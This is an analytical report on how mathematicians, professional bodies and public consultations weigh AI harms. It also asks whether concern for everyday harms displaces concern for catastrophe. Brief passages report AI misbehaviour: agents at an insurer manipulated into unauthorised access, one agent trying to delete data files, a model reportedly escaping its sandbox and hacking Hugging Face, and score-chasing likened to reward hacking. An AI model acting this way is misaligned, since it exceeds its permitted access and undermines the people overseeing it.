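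第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the reasoning behind a joint warning by 25 Fields medallists. A mathematician who solves a famous problem has usually found a new method, which colleagues then discuss and simplify, sometimes for decades, until students can learn it. Solved problems were therefore a fair sign that understanding was growing. An AI company that races to solve more of them can raise the count without adding much understanding. Hurried announcements also leave little time to credit earlier work, which has led to plagiarism disputes, and students may lose the practice that makes them researchers.

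The first part of this argument closely resembles a problem in technical safety research, where a system trained to raise a score may do so without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The medallists made this connection themselves, calling the trouble in mathematics part of "broader alignment issues" that affect other professions and society.

Some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that standards of proof and understanding have always changed, and compared difficult problem-solving to the once-prized skill of determining longitude, which satellite navigation made unnecessary. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most but blamed the profession too. He pointed out that universities had for years rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they published, so it was strange to complain when machines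 became efficient at producing them. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) accepted that there was a crisis but said that many mathematicians, himself included, are driven mainly by the wish to solve problems. He did not want a declaration to suggest that their attitude was wrong.

Tao acknowledged that the medallists had not had time for the wide consultation that went into the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. The International Mathematical Union, which represents mathematicians worldwide, endorsed the earlier declaration, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. The declaration asks companies to meet the standards expected of academic research (University of Edinburgh), and governments to increase public oversight of AI and pay for public computing (The Next Web).

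Neither declaration bound the companies, which kept releasing AI proofs. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) reports that in October the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a review with more practical aims, including better education and independent checks of AI-generated results.

### Academies and catastrophe

Five days after the medallists' declaration, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about a much larger danger. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI and what it meant for humanity. According to Коваленко's *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (2026), the signatories wanted the society to declare an emergency and use its authority to persuade the government and the media. Almost 200 researchers had signed by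 the next day (*Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, Times Higher Education, 2026), and about 500 mathematicians eventually added their support.

The organisers tried to rule out suspicion of industry influence. The original signatories stated that they had no significant involvement with AI companies, and Tao was not eligible because he had worked with the industry. Green (2026) argued in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians could see how fast AI was developing without relying on the companies' publicity.

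The letter's argument about speed is good, because in three months those who wrote it had watched models go from roughly the level of a strong student to solving open research questions. Their expertise is much less helpful for estimating the chance that such models kill everyone. Luckhurst (2026) notes in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that the letter followed warnings from AI executives of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

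A request to warn the country about a danger to humanity led to a Royal Society meeting on 29 October. About 300 people attended in person, and Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* puts the online audience at more than 750. By the society's description, quoted in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), the discussion was about the future of mathematics. The topics listed are proof, human understanding, publishing, recognition and the prospects of young researchers, but not extinction. Luckhurst doubted that a conference was what the 42 had in mind.

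The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine have gone further into catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked for a study of AI and biosecurity, which the academies published in March 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. It concluded that AI tools could help design simple structures such as toxins but could not yet design a new virus from scratch, partly for lack of data. Six months later, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to write complete genomes for working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and the scientists started from a known one, so the result does not simply prove the academies wrong, but it does show how quickly such a review can need updating.

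Other professional bodies resisted the focus on catastrophe. In July 2023 BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, published an open letter arguing that AI was a force for good and not an existential threat. More than 1,300 people signed the letter, which recommended professional standards and a code of conduct for people who work on AI.

Some mathematicians are working directly on the danger from AI. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research to found the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to give AI safety better theoretical foundations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined its scientific advisory panel because he did not know how worried to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation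 (0.1% of about 8.2 billion people). Nobody knows whether their work could achieve such a reduction, and Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI would do far more in the short term.

### Members' interests and members' knowledge

Professional bodies exist partly to look after their members, so critics have reason to ask whether appeals to "safety" are sometimes meant to protect jobs. Nguyen pointed out that AI upsets a system that gives prizes and prestige to the first person to solve a hard problem. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) compared the medallists' worry to the habit of browsing library shelves, which people treasured but gave up once they could search online.

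The suspicion of self-interest is stronger where money is at stake. Psychologists compete with chatbots for clients. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the state's ban on AI therapy, which protects patients from untested products but also shields social workers from a cheap competitor. BCS, which called for professional standards, awards professional qualifications and could benefit if such standards were adopted.

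A profession's interests do not always lead it to favour restriction, though. If professions only wanted to protect their work, radiologists should be among the most hostile to AI, since reading scans was one of the first medical tasks that AI did well. But their college favours AI, and Harden complained that gaps in regulation had kept it from fulfilling its potential. The college may still be self-interested, because the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than the college says the country needs, and AI could relieve its overworked members.

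Readers have more reason to consider who benefits from a claim when it can't be tested. Anyone can check whether the dengue vaccine suits all children, whatever the specialist who raised the question stands to gain. Trials can show whether a chatbot helps people with depression as much as a therapist does, and the psychologists asked for trials. But no experiment can settle whether understanding is the true purpose of mathematics.

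Learned societies can no longer rely simply on their best defence, that they supply knowledge labs lack. OpenAI had 262 doctors help build HealthBench, and Anthropic pays biologists to judge its models. But a lab chooses which experts to hire and what to ask them, and it can decide what to publish. The Royal Society needed nobody's permission to test a downloadable model on vaccines and climate science, or to publish what its students found. With a private model, however, a lab's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around the safeguards.

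Expert bodies can also misjudge AI. The Leiden Declaration told policymakers, "Don't believe the hype", because technology companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate their products' capabilities. Companies do have that incentive, but by September 2026 many leading mathematicians were alarmed by what the products could actually do.

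## What consultation responses show

Consultations put the same questions to companies, professions, campaigners and members of the public, so they allow a rough comparison of the harms each group raises. But unlike the mathematicians and psychologists who warned about AI, respondents don't choose the subject. The public body running the consultation chooses it, writes the questions and usually summarises the answers.

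The table covers three consultations about particular uses of AI and one about the most capable general-purpose models.

| Consultation | What the body asked | Who answered | Harms named | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper, March to June 2023 | Could existing regulators apply five principles to AI? | More than 400 written responses | Privacy breaches, cyberattacks, election interference, misinformation and others; "a few" raised existential risk | £10 million for regulators, no new legal duty, a case for later rules on powerful models |
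| MHRA call for evidence, December 2025 to February 2026 | Are the rules for health AI sufficient, and who should be liable for harm? | 761 responses: 511 from individuals, 238 from organisations, 12 unstated | Wrong diagnoses, over-reliance on AI, misuse of patient data, declining performance | The health commission used the findings in its September report |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) draft, June to July 2026 | Do 12 practices suit financial firms that adopt AI? | 123 published respondents, mostly businesses and trade bodies | A large trade body broadly accepted the draft's own list, which included opaque models and cyberattacks | Final report in October, still voluntary |
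| European Commission on general-purpose AI, July to September 2024 | How should a code handle transparency, copyright and systemic risk? | Almost 430 submissions | The questionnaire itself listed harms from bias to loss of control | A code in July 2025 that names four risks |

### Support for regulators, with conditions

Nearly all respondents to the white paper agreed that existing regulators were best placed to apply its principles, according to DSIT. But they argued that the government would have to make regulators more capable first. Some wanted an AI law and a new AI regulator, because no specific body would oversee the framework.

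Regulators described their own expertise as uneven. Of those that answered a question about what support they needed, more than a quarter said more AI expertise would help. They also noted that some emerging risks did not fall clearly within any existing remit. Most respondents overall favoured a shared pool of AI experts. The government instead offered regulators funding for their own skills and tools, because they had asked for help suited to their fields.

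Most respondents also agreed that a legal duty to take account of the principles would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, though nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out. Around a third thought the framework needed further, targeted legislation. Ministers did not introduce the duty. On this and the expert pool, they departed from what most respondents had supported, as they were entitled to do because consultation responses are not binding.

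The white paper included separate questions about foundation models, including whether measuring the computing power used to train them could help to govern them. Many respondents thought these models might need their own approach. One difficulty they raised was deciding who is legally responsible for harm. When asked about voluntary tools, a small number called for a watchdog for foundation models.

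DSIT reports that "a few" respondents were concerned about existential risk, without giving a number. They raised it in response to the last general question, which asked what the framework had missed. The subject was already getting public attention. On 30 May 2023, three weeks before the consultation closed, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But people who feared extinction may not have thought the consultation was the place to discuss it, because most of the questions were about regulators and their principles.

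In her foreword to the government's response, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the UK's approach. She did not quote the companies or say which parts they supported. By then the approach combined sector regulation with voluntary measures for developers and international cooperation on safety, so a lab could have supported it mainly because it imposed no binding rules on labs. The statement is good evidence that the four companies did not oppose sector regulation, but weak evidence that they thought it sufficient.

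### Patients and industry on health AI

In its call for evidence, the MHRA asked how the current rules affected innovation. Among patients and members of the public, 77% thought the rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive (MHRA (2026)). Health professionals leaned towards the patients' view, with 52% calling the rules loose and 37% restrictive. Healthcare providers leaned towards industry's view, with 48% calling them restrictive and 38% loose.

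The wording of the question probably widened the gap. Respondents had to choose one point on a scale from "too restrictive" to "too loose", which the form explained as stifling innovation and risking patient safety, respectively. A company that found approval too slow and monitoring after sale too weak could not give both answers.

Answers to other questions suggest that many companies did hold both views. A majority of every group, including industry, thought the rules on safety and performance standards, clinical evidence and post-market surveillance were insufficient. For surveillance, that majority ranged only from 61% to 68% across groups. But on safety standards, 46% of patients strongly disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, compared with 5% of industry respondents.

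The two groups differed much more on data. About 82% of patients and members of the public thought the rules on data governance and privacy were insufficient, compared with 37% of industry respondents. Stricter tests of a device's accuracy would do little to settle this disagreement, because patients worried about consent and about companies profiting from NHS records, while industry respondents wanted clearer frameworks for getting access to data.

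Respondents also disagreed about how well the law handles liability. Three quarters of patients and members of the public called existing laws unfit for AI. Most industry respondents (62%) thought the laws worked in most cases but left some uncertainty, and another 14% considered them sufficient. Some respondents wanted the clinician to be liable when a patient is harmed, others wanted the healthcare provider or the manufacturer to be liable, and many wanted them to share liability.

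The written answers mostly described harms that a doctor or patient might encounter. One health professional wanted a central system for reporting misdiagnoses, wrong treatment recommendations and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Others warned that clinicians might trust AI over their own judgement, or that a system's performance might decline unnoticed. Some raised AI's environmental impact, although no question had mentioned it.

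The MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025) contains eight policy questions, none of which invited comment on catastrophic risk. The closest was the question on post-market surveillance, which included a prompt suggesting that respondents might consider the challenges of "foundation models and highly capable agentic AI". Respondents could also upload documents or use a box for other evidence, where someone worried about AI-designed pathogens could have raised the subject. But the agency had asked for views on the rules for AI health technologies, and a medical device regulator could do little with an answer about biological weapons.

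The published list of organisations includes medical royal colleges, charities such as Mind, campaigners such as Privacy International, and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on it, but they may have responded, since organisations could ask the agency not to name them. Google could also contribute through the commission itself. The list is an imperfect record of who took part, and it includes BCS twice, once under its initials and once as the British Computer Society.

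### Finance without the frontier labs

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is aimed at the boards and senior managers of financial firms. In its first consultation question, the FSB asked whether the draft had missed any substantive risks, but limited the question to risks from "AI adoption by financial institutions". A footnote about cyberattacks does mention AI models that can find security flaws and write working exploits without human help. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some would help firms respond to those risks.

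The FSB's June questions were narrow in scope, but it was also concerned about frontier models. Its chair, Bailey, sent the G20 a warning about them less than six weeks after the consultation closed on 22 July. The questions alone would not have shown that he thought the subject urgent that summer.

The FSB (2026) published a list of 123 respondents. Only 17 (14%) are individuals, compared with 68% of the MHRA's respondents who gave their status. The rest include banks, insurers, card companies, stock exchanges, consultancies and small AI firms. Finance Watch and Better Markets, which campaign for tighter financial regulation, are among the few groups that speak mainly for the public. No frontier lab is listed, though respondents could ask the FSB not to publish their answers.

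The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for banks and other capital markets firms, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks. Its *Response to Consultation* welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can also create risks. The point has some substance, because a bank without AI may be slower to detect fraud, but it also suits an industry that wants few obstacles to adoption. GFMA asked the FSB to keep its approach flexible and principles-based.

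The FSB's final report, published on 15 October, kept the practices voluntary and added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one case study, tests at a large life insurer found that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. A frontier lab might study the same behaviour as an early sign of losing control of AI, but the FSB treated it as a problem for the insurer to manage.

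### A questionnaire that listed catastrophes

In its 2024 consultation, the European Commission addressed catastrophe much more directly. It gave respondents a list of possible systemic risks from general-purpose models and asked whether the list was complete. The list included major accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also included bias, discrimination, false information and loss of privacy, so respondents with either view of AI safety could find familiar harms on it.

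Some of the almost 430 submissions dealt with subjects other than these dangers. The consultation also covered copyright and the information that developers must disclose, and publishers, musicians and other rights holders had strong reasons to answer the questions on those subjects. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many people wanted the code to cover weapons or discrimination.

Independent experts wrote the code over several drafts, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process that month, complaining that the draft did not protect people's right to reliable information.

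There was a legal argument for the narrower list, because models less capable than those the AI Act's systemic risk rules cover can also discriminate against job applicants. But the change shows that the people who write the final text can still give less weight to everyday harms named in a consultation.

### What labs and campaigners asked for

The labs' positions are clearer in what they wrote themselves. In the spring of 2023, while the white paper consultation was open, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked how governments and companies could hold AI systems accountable. Google and Google DeepMind's joint response was close to the British approach. They wanted a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which a central technical body would advise the regulators of fields such as health and finance, instead of a new department for AI. They argued that AI raises different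 issues in each field and that existing regulators know those fields best.

OpenAI put more emphasis on the models themselves. It supported registration and licensing for future versions of the most capable foundation models, which would involve the government before a hospital or bank had put a model to use. Anthropic recommended that developers register large training runs and that outsiders test models before release, with the strictness of assessment depending on what a model could do. The British government later named all three companies among the supporters of its approach, though they had quite different ideas about where the main danger lay.

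In its July 2023 assessment of the white paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that existing regulators covered large parts of the economy only partly or not at all. For example, no regulator has a comprehensive remit over how employers use AI in recruitment. The institute wanted the government to use an "expansive definition" of AI safety at the Bletchley summit. It accepted that advanced models could bring new dangers, but wanted the term to include harms that people were already suffering.

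Doctors' organisations used "safety" more narrowly in their evidence to the MHRA. One medical royal college, which the agency does not name, wrote that "Speed of implementation cannot be prioritised over safety" and called for scrutiny, risk management and governance. Professional bodies also warned that staff might rely too much on AI and stop exercising their own judgement. They were concerned about danger in the clinic, where even a very accurate product could be unsafe if nobody checked it for mistakes.

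Charities were concerned with who would benefit or suffer. One told the MHRA that health AI needed much more clarity about equity and its effects in practice, but not a complete overhaul of the rules. An average accuracy score can hide unequal performance. Suppose a skin cancer tool is right for 95% of patients with light skin and 70% of those with dark skin, and nine in ten patients in its trial have light skin. Its overall score would be 92.5%, although it fails almost a third of the patients with dark skin. Some regulators would call that a safety failure and others a fairness failure.

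The same company can also ask for different things when a government changes the question. In February 2025 the White House invited ideas for sustaining American dominance in AI and avoiding burdensome rules. OpenAI, which had supported licensing two years earlier, asked for relief from state AI laws and a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Anthropic still wanted the government to test models for national security risks, but also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a large expansion of electricity supply. The wording of the question was only one influence, since the US had a new president and competition between the labs had increased.

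### Who answers, and who sums up

People choose whether to answer a consultation, and those with strong views have more reason to do so. This could distort the MHRA's 77%. If only 40% of the public thought the rules were too loose, but those people were five times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would send 200 responses for every 60 from the others, or 77% of the total. The true figure could equally be higher than 77%, if the people most worried about AI were less likely to hear about the consultation or had less time to respond.

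Industry's answers have a similar problem, because companies that found the rules expensive had a commercial reason to respond. A trade association may also represent hundreds of firms in one response, which counts the same as an individual patient's, so percentages of responses don't measure how many people or companies hold a view.

The commission's other research suggests that some opinions were also less settled than they looked. Its chair and deputy chair wrote that views became more nuanced when people could explore real examples and practical trade-offs. A patient who ticks "too loose" on a form might accept quicker approval of a tool that detects a cancer doctors often miss. Workshops can bring out such judgements, but organisers can influence the result through the examples they choose.

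Summaries of the responses are selective too. The MHRA gave percentages for its multiple-choice questions but described the written answers with words such as "many" and "some". The white paper summary did much the same, so readers can't tell whether the "few" respondents concerned about existential risk were three people or twenty. The body that writes the summary is also developing a policy, so it has a reason to stress the support it received. Readers can check the summary only if the body publishes the original responses, as the FSB did unless a respondent objected.

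The hardest result to interpret is when responses don't mention a harm, because people rarely volunteer an answer they might readily choose from a list. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in an experiment described in their 1981 book. They asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" when it was listed as an option, but only about 5% gave an answer of that kind when they had to use their own words.

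Consultation respondents are usually better informed than people in a general survey, so the harms a consultation lists may influence their answers less. Still, the European Commission listed loss of control and the MHRA did not, so more comments about it to the Commission would not prove that Europeans fear it more than British patients do. A fairer test would give randomly chosen patients, doctors, bankers and AI researchers the same list of harms, from a wrong dose to an engineered pandemic, and ask which ones they want public bodies to prevent.

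## Whether concern for one kind of harm displaces the other

Even governments that worry equally about a wrong dose and an engineered pandemic have to decide how to divide money, staff and time between them, and people on each side complain that the other gets too much. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers fixing today's brittle systems and can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. A House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

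The reverse claim is that a focus on domain harm takes support away from work on catastrophe. Leicht comes close to making this claim in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, where he argues that a mass movement for AI safety could not win people over with complicated arguments about loss of control, so it would have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality and the environment. If he is right, a government might satisfy such a movement with a law on layoffs or data centres and leave the most capable models untested.

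Both claims are causal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the first into steps. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did increase investment, attention to present harms would not necessarily fall. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could draw attention away from those harms.

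To show displacement, one has to show that work on one harm would have received more of something if the other harm had not taken it. The evidence needed depends on the resource:

| Resource | What would show displacement | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Reading about one harm makes people worry less about the other | More people name one harm than the other |
| Media coverage | Editors drop stories about one harm to make room for the other | One harm's share of a growing total falls |
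| Money | A ministry or donor moves funds from one to the other | One budget is larger |
| Skilled staff | Specialists change fields and nobody replaces them | One body employs more specialists |
| Legislative time | A bill fails or shrinks because legislators took up the other subject | One bill passes and the other doesn't |

### Public concern

The best evidence concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite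 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how much impact it would have. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.

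| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of these six numbers are positive, whereas they should be negative if talk of extinction distracted people. Only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

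The exception is the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, which only just missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger June sample. However, half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the repeat could have missed an effect confined to Britain.

The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants gave their ratings after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might affect them differently. They could also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas a minister with £10 million to spend has to divide it between them.

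Surveys also suggest that many people hold both worries. In May 2026, seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic impact, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. These figures are high enough that the two groups must overlap considerably, but the polls cannot show whether one worry affects the other.

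The experiments so far contradict the claim that stories about extinction make people care less about immediate harms. Whether stories about immediate harms make people care less about extinction is still an open question. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read about immediate dangers, but their article concentrates on the effects of the headlines about existential risk.

### From worry to action

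People may worry about a danger and do nothing about it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, examined this in a randomised trial in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the organisation had promised to measure real actions as well as intentions. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

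Environmental harm scored highest on the trial's index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. If the trial kept the eight groups originally planned, each had about 430 people, enough to detect a large gap but not to rank harms with similar scores reliably.

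The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), another account of Social Change Lab's research, reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern. This may not contradict the index, because people can be most concerned about one harm but more willing to act on another that feels closer to their own lives.

An earlier message test had a similar result on extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children mobilised people most and those about existential risk least. They suggest several reasons, including that people tend to avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth.

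Neither study tested whether people who acted on one harm became less willing to act on another. Social Change Lab's petition was about AI regulation in general, so someone who signed it because of a data centre's water use might also have been helping the case for testing frontier models. But the results give campaigners a reason to talk less about extinction, and if many did, legislators might hear less about it.

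Campaigners can also use one harm to introduce the other. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who recorded their reactions on dials. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, went on to OpenAI's model escaping its sandbox and hacking Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and do not represent the public, but these suggest that describing present harms first can make catastrophe easier to believe.

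### Media coverage

Displacement seems more plausible in the news than in people's thinking, because editors have limited space. Hoes and Gilardi write that alarmist coverage often matches existential risk themes, citing research on British headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

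A topic's share of coverage can fall even as the number of stories about it rises. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about biased AI and 50 about extinction in one year, then 120 and 180 the next. Stories about bias fall from 67% of the total to 40%, although there are 20 more of them. To show displacement, a researcher would have to estimate how many stories about bias the papers would have published without the extinction stories.

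Coverage of one harm can also lead to coverage of the other. The *Nature* editorial about present risks responded to the publicity about extinction, as did a *Washington Post* article a week later that called AI catastrophe "a purely hypothetical risk". Both gave critics of the catastrophic view a large audience. Leicht thinks that prominent coverage, including *Time* magazine covers, failed to turn loss of control into a popular political cause. These examples are evidence that one subject does not always drive out the other, but they are too few to settle whether it does on average.

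### Public money

British spending on AI safety looks very unequal at first. In February 2024 the UK government offered regulators £10 million and said it had invested £100 million in AISI. Split equally among the 13 regulators that ministers had asked for plans, the £10 million would have come to about £770,000 each. The next year DSIT allocated £66 million to AISI for 2025/26 alone.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the £10 million was an extra fund and regulators also pay for AI work from their ordinary budgets, while AISI spends its whole budget on AI. The FCA, for example, had a budget of about £780 million in 2025/26. If it spent 1% of that on AI, the total would be £7.8 million, most of the amount that ministers had offered all the regulators together.

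The budget comparison also looks very different in the United States. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in the 2024 fiscal year, when the FDA's budget was roughly $7 billion, about 700 times as much. This gap does not show that regulating medicines and food displaces work on catastrophic risk, because only a small part of the FDA's money concerns AI, and nobody thinks Congress would have given the rest to a model-testing institute.

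Much of the money could not have moved from one side to the other. The FCA gets its funding from fees on financial firms. It cannot give those fees to AISI, and closing AISI would not have changed them. AISI's £66 million was about 0.5% of DSIT's £13.9 billion research budget. That budget also included £184 million for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, so money taken from AISI might well have gone to a project unrelated to AI safety.

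In the February 2024 announcement, the government also promised nearly £90 million for nine AI research hubs, in areas such as healthcare and chemistry, and £19 million for 21 projects on trusted and responsible AI. If the regulators received less because money went elsewhere, it could as easily have gone to the hubs.

The total was not fixed either. DSIT planned a day-to-day budget of £917.8 million for 2026/27, up £242.3 million from its last revised budget for the year before. That increase is 24 times the regulators' fund. Ministers could therefore have expanded funding for either regulators or AISI without cutting the other, though the increase does not prove that either got more.

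Private donors may be less able to fund both kinds of work. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, estimate that civic work on AI safety receives less than 0.1% of global AI funding, and they describe the groups that share it as split between those working on immediate harms and those working on extinction. A foundation that supports one group may have nothing left for the other. Yet money for present harms grew after extinction became a prominent subject. In November 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and in October 2025 a group of foundations promised another $500 million over five years. Some of that giving may have been a reaction to the attention catastrophe was getting.

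It is therefore unproven that public spending on either kind of harm has displaced spending on the other. A budget paper showing that officials chose between a regulator's request and AISI's would be better evidence.

### Skilled staff

Staff numbers are harder to increase than budgets, because few people can test a frontier model well and the labs pay them far more than governments do. By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, and Ofcom had 60 AI experts. A regulator that loses its only machine learning specialist to AISI may take a year to find another, even if it has the money.

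Work on the two kinds of harm can draw on the same people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risk in 2023 that covered bias and privacy as well as safety. In February 2024 Elham Tabassi, who had led that work, became chief technology officer of the new US AI Safety Institute within NIST. But NIST continued its broader work, and that July it published a companion document on generative AI that listed twelve risks, including harmful bias, loss of privacy and help with chemical or biological weapons.

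The clearest change inside a single institution was AISI's decision in February 2025 to stop focusing on bias. A researcher there who might have studied biased hiring tools would now be more likely to study cyberattacks, so work on one kind of present harm declined. It is less clear that fear of catastrophe was the reason, since the government was also trying to attract AI investment and stay close to the Trump administration, which was hostile to work on bias.

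Everyday harm stayed in AISI's programme after the change. A few months later, techUK (2025) described the institute as investigating whether AI could disrupt society or manipulate people's opinions. AISI's later research included a survey of how many people in the UK used AI for emotional support, a subject closer to the psychologists' worries than to biological weapons.

Some of AISI's expertise also reaches regulators directly, through its support for HSE's research on process safety and its work with the Bank of England. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by 2026, according to DSIT, and no sector regulator is likely to match that experience. If AISI is free to share what it learns about how a model fails, it can help regulators whose firms use that model. A specialist who left a regulator for AISI might then still help the regulator.

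Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Kasirzadeh reports that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risk. Extinction clearly did not dominate the published research, whatever its effect on public debate. The review is less informative about frontier labs, which publish much of their safety research without peer review, and it ends just as the state institutes began hiring.

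Political decisions can also shrink both sides at once. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, and in June it gave the US institute a narrower brief. Neither decision moved specialists from medicines to biosecurity or the reverse. The AISI case shows one subject becoming a lower priority in staffing within one institute, but the wider claim remains untested.

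### Legislative time

Several legislatures have recently passed laws on both kinds of harm. In autumn 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on catastrophic risk and, two weeks later, SB 243 on companion chatbots. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 and passed its frontier model law the following year. Legislative time and political capital are limited, but these cases contradict the strong claim that lawmakers can deal with only one kind of harm.

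The same people often take up both kinds of harm. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal evaluation of advanced AI systems. A month later they introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children.

Concern about present harm has also helped protect laws on frontier AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have threatened rules on deepfakes and chatbots as well as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Children's groups and musicians opposed it alongside people who feared catastrophe. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise because she thought it did too little to protect children and artists, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Groups concerned only with catastrophe would probably have struggled to win by that margin.

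Officials have also used the sector view to argue against frontier rules. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. France, Germany and Italy had argued similarly in November 2023, when they opposed binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act and said the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. These cases are the best evidence for the reverse claim, because people with power over a bill used a focus on particular uses to resist rules for models. But the effect was limited, since the Act kept rules for general-purpose models and Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto. Companies had also lobbied hard against SB 1047, so the argument about high-risk settings may not have been decisive.

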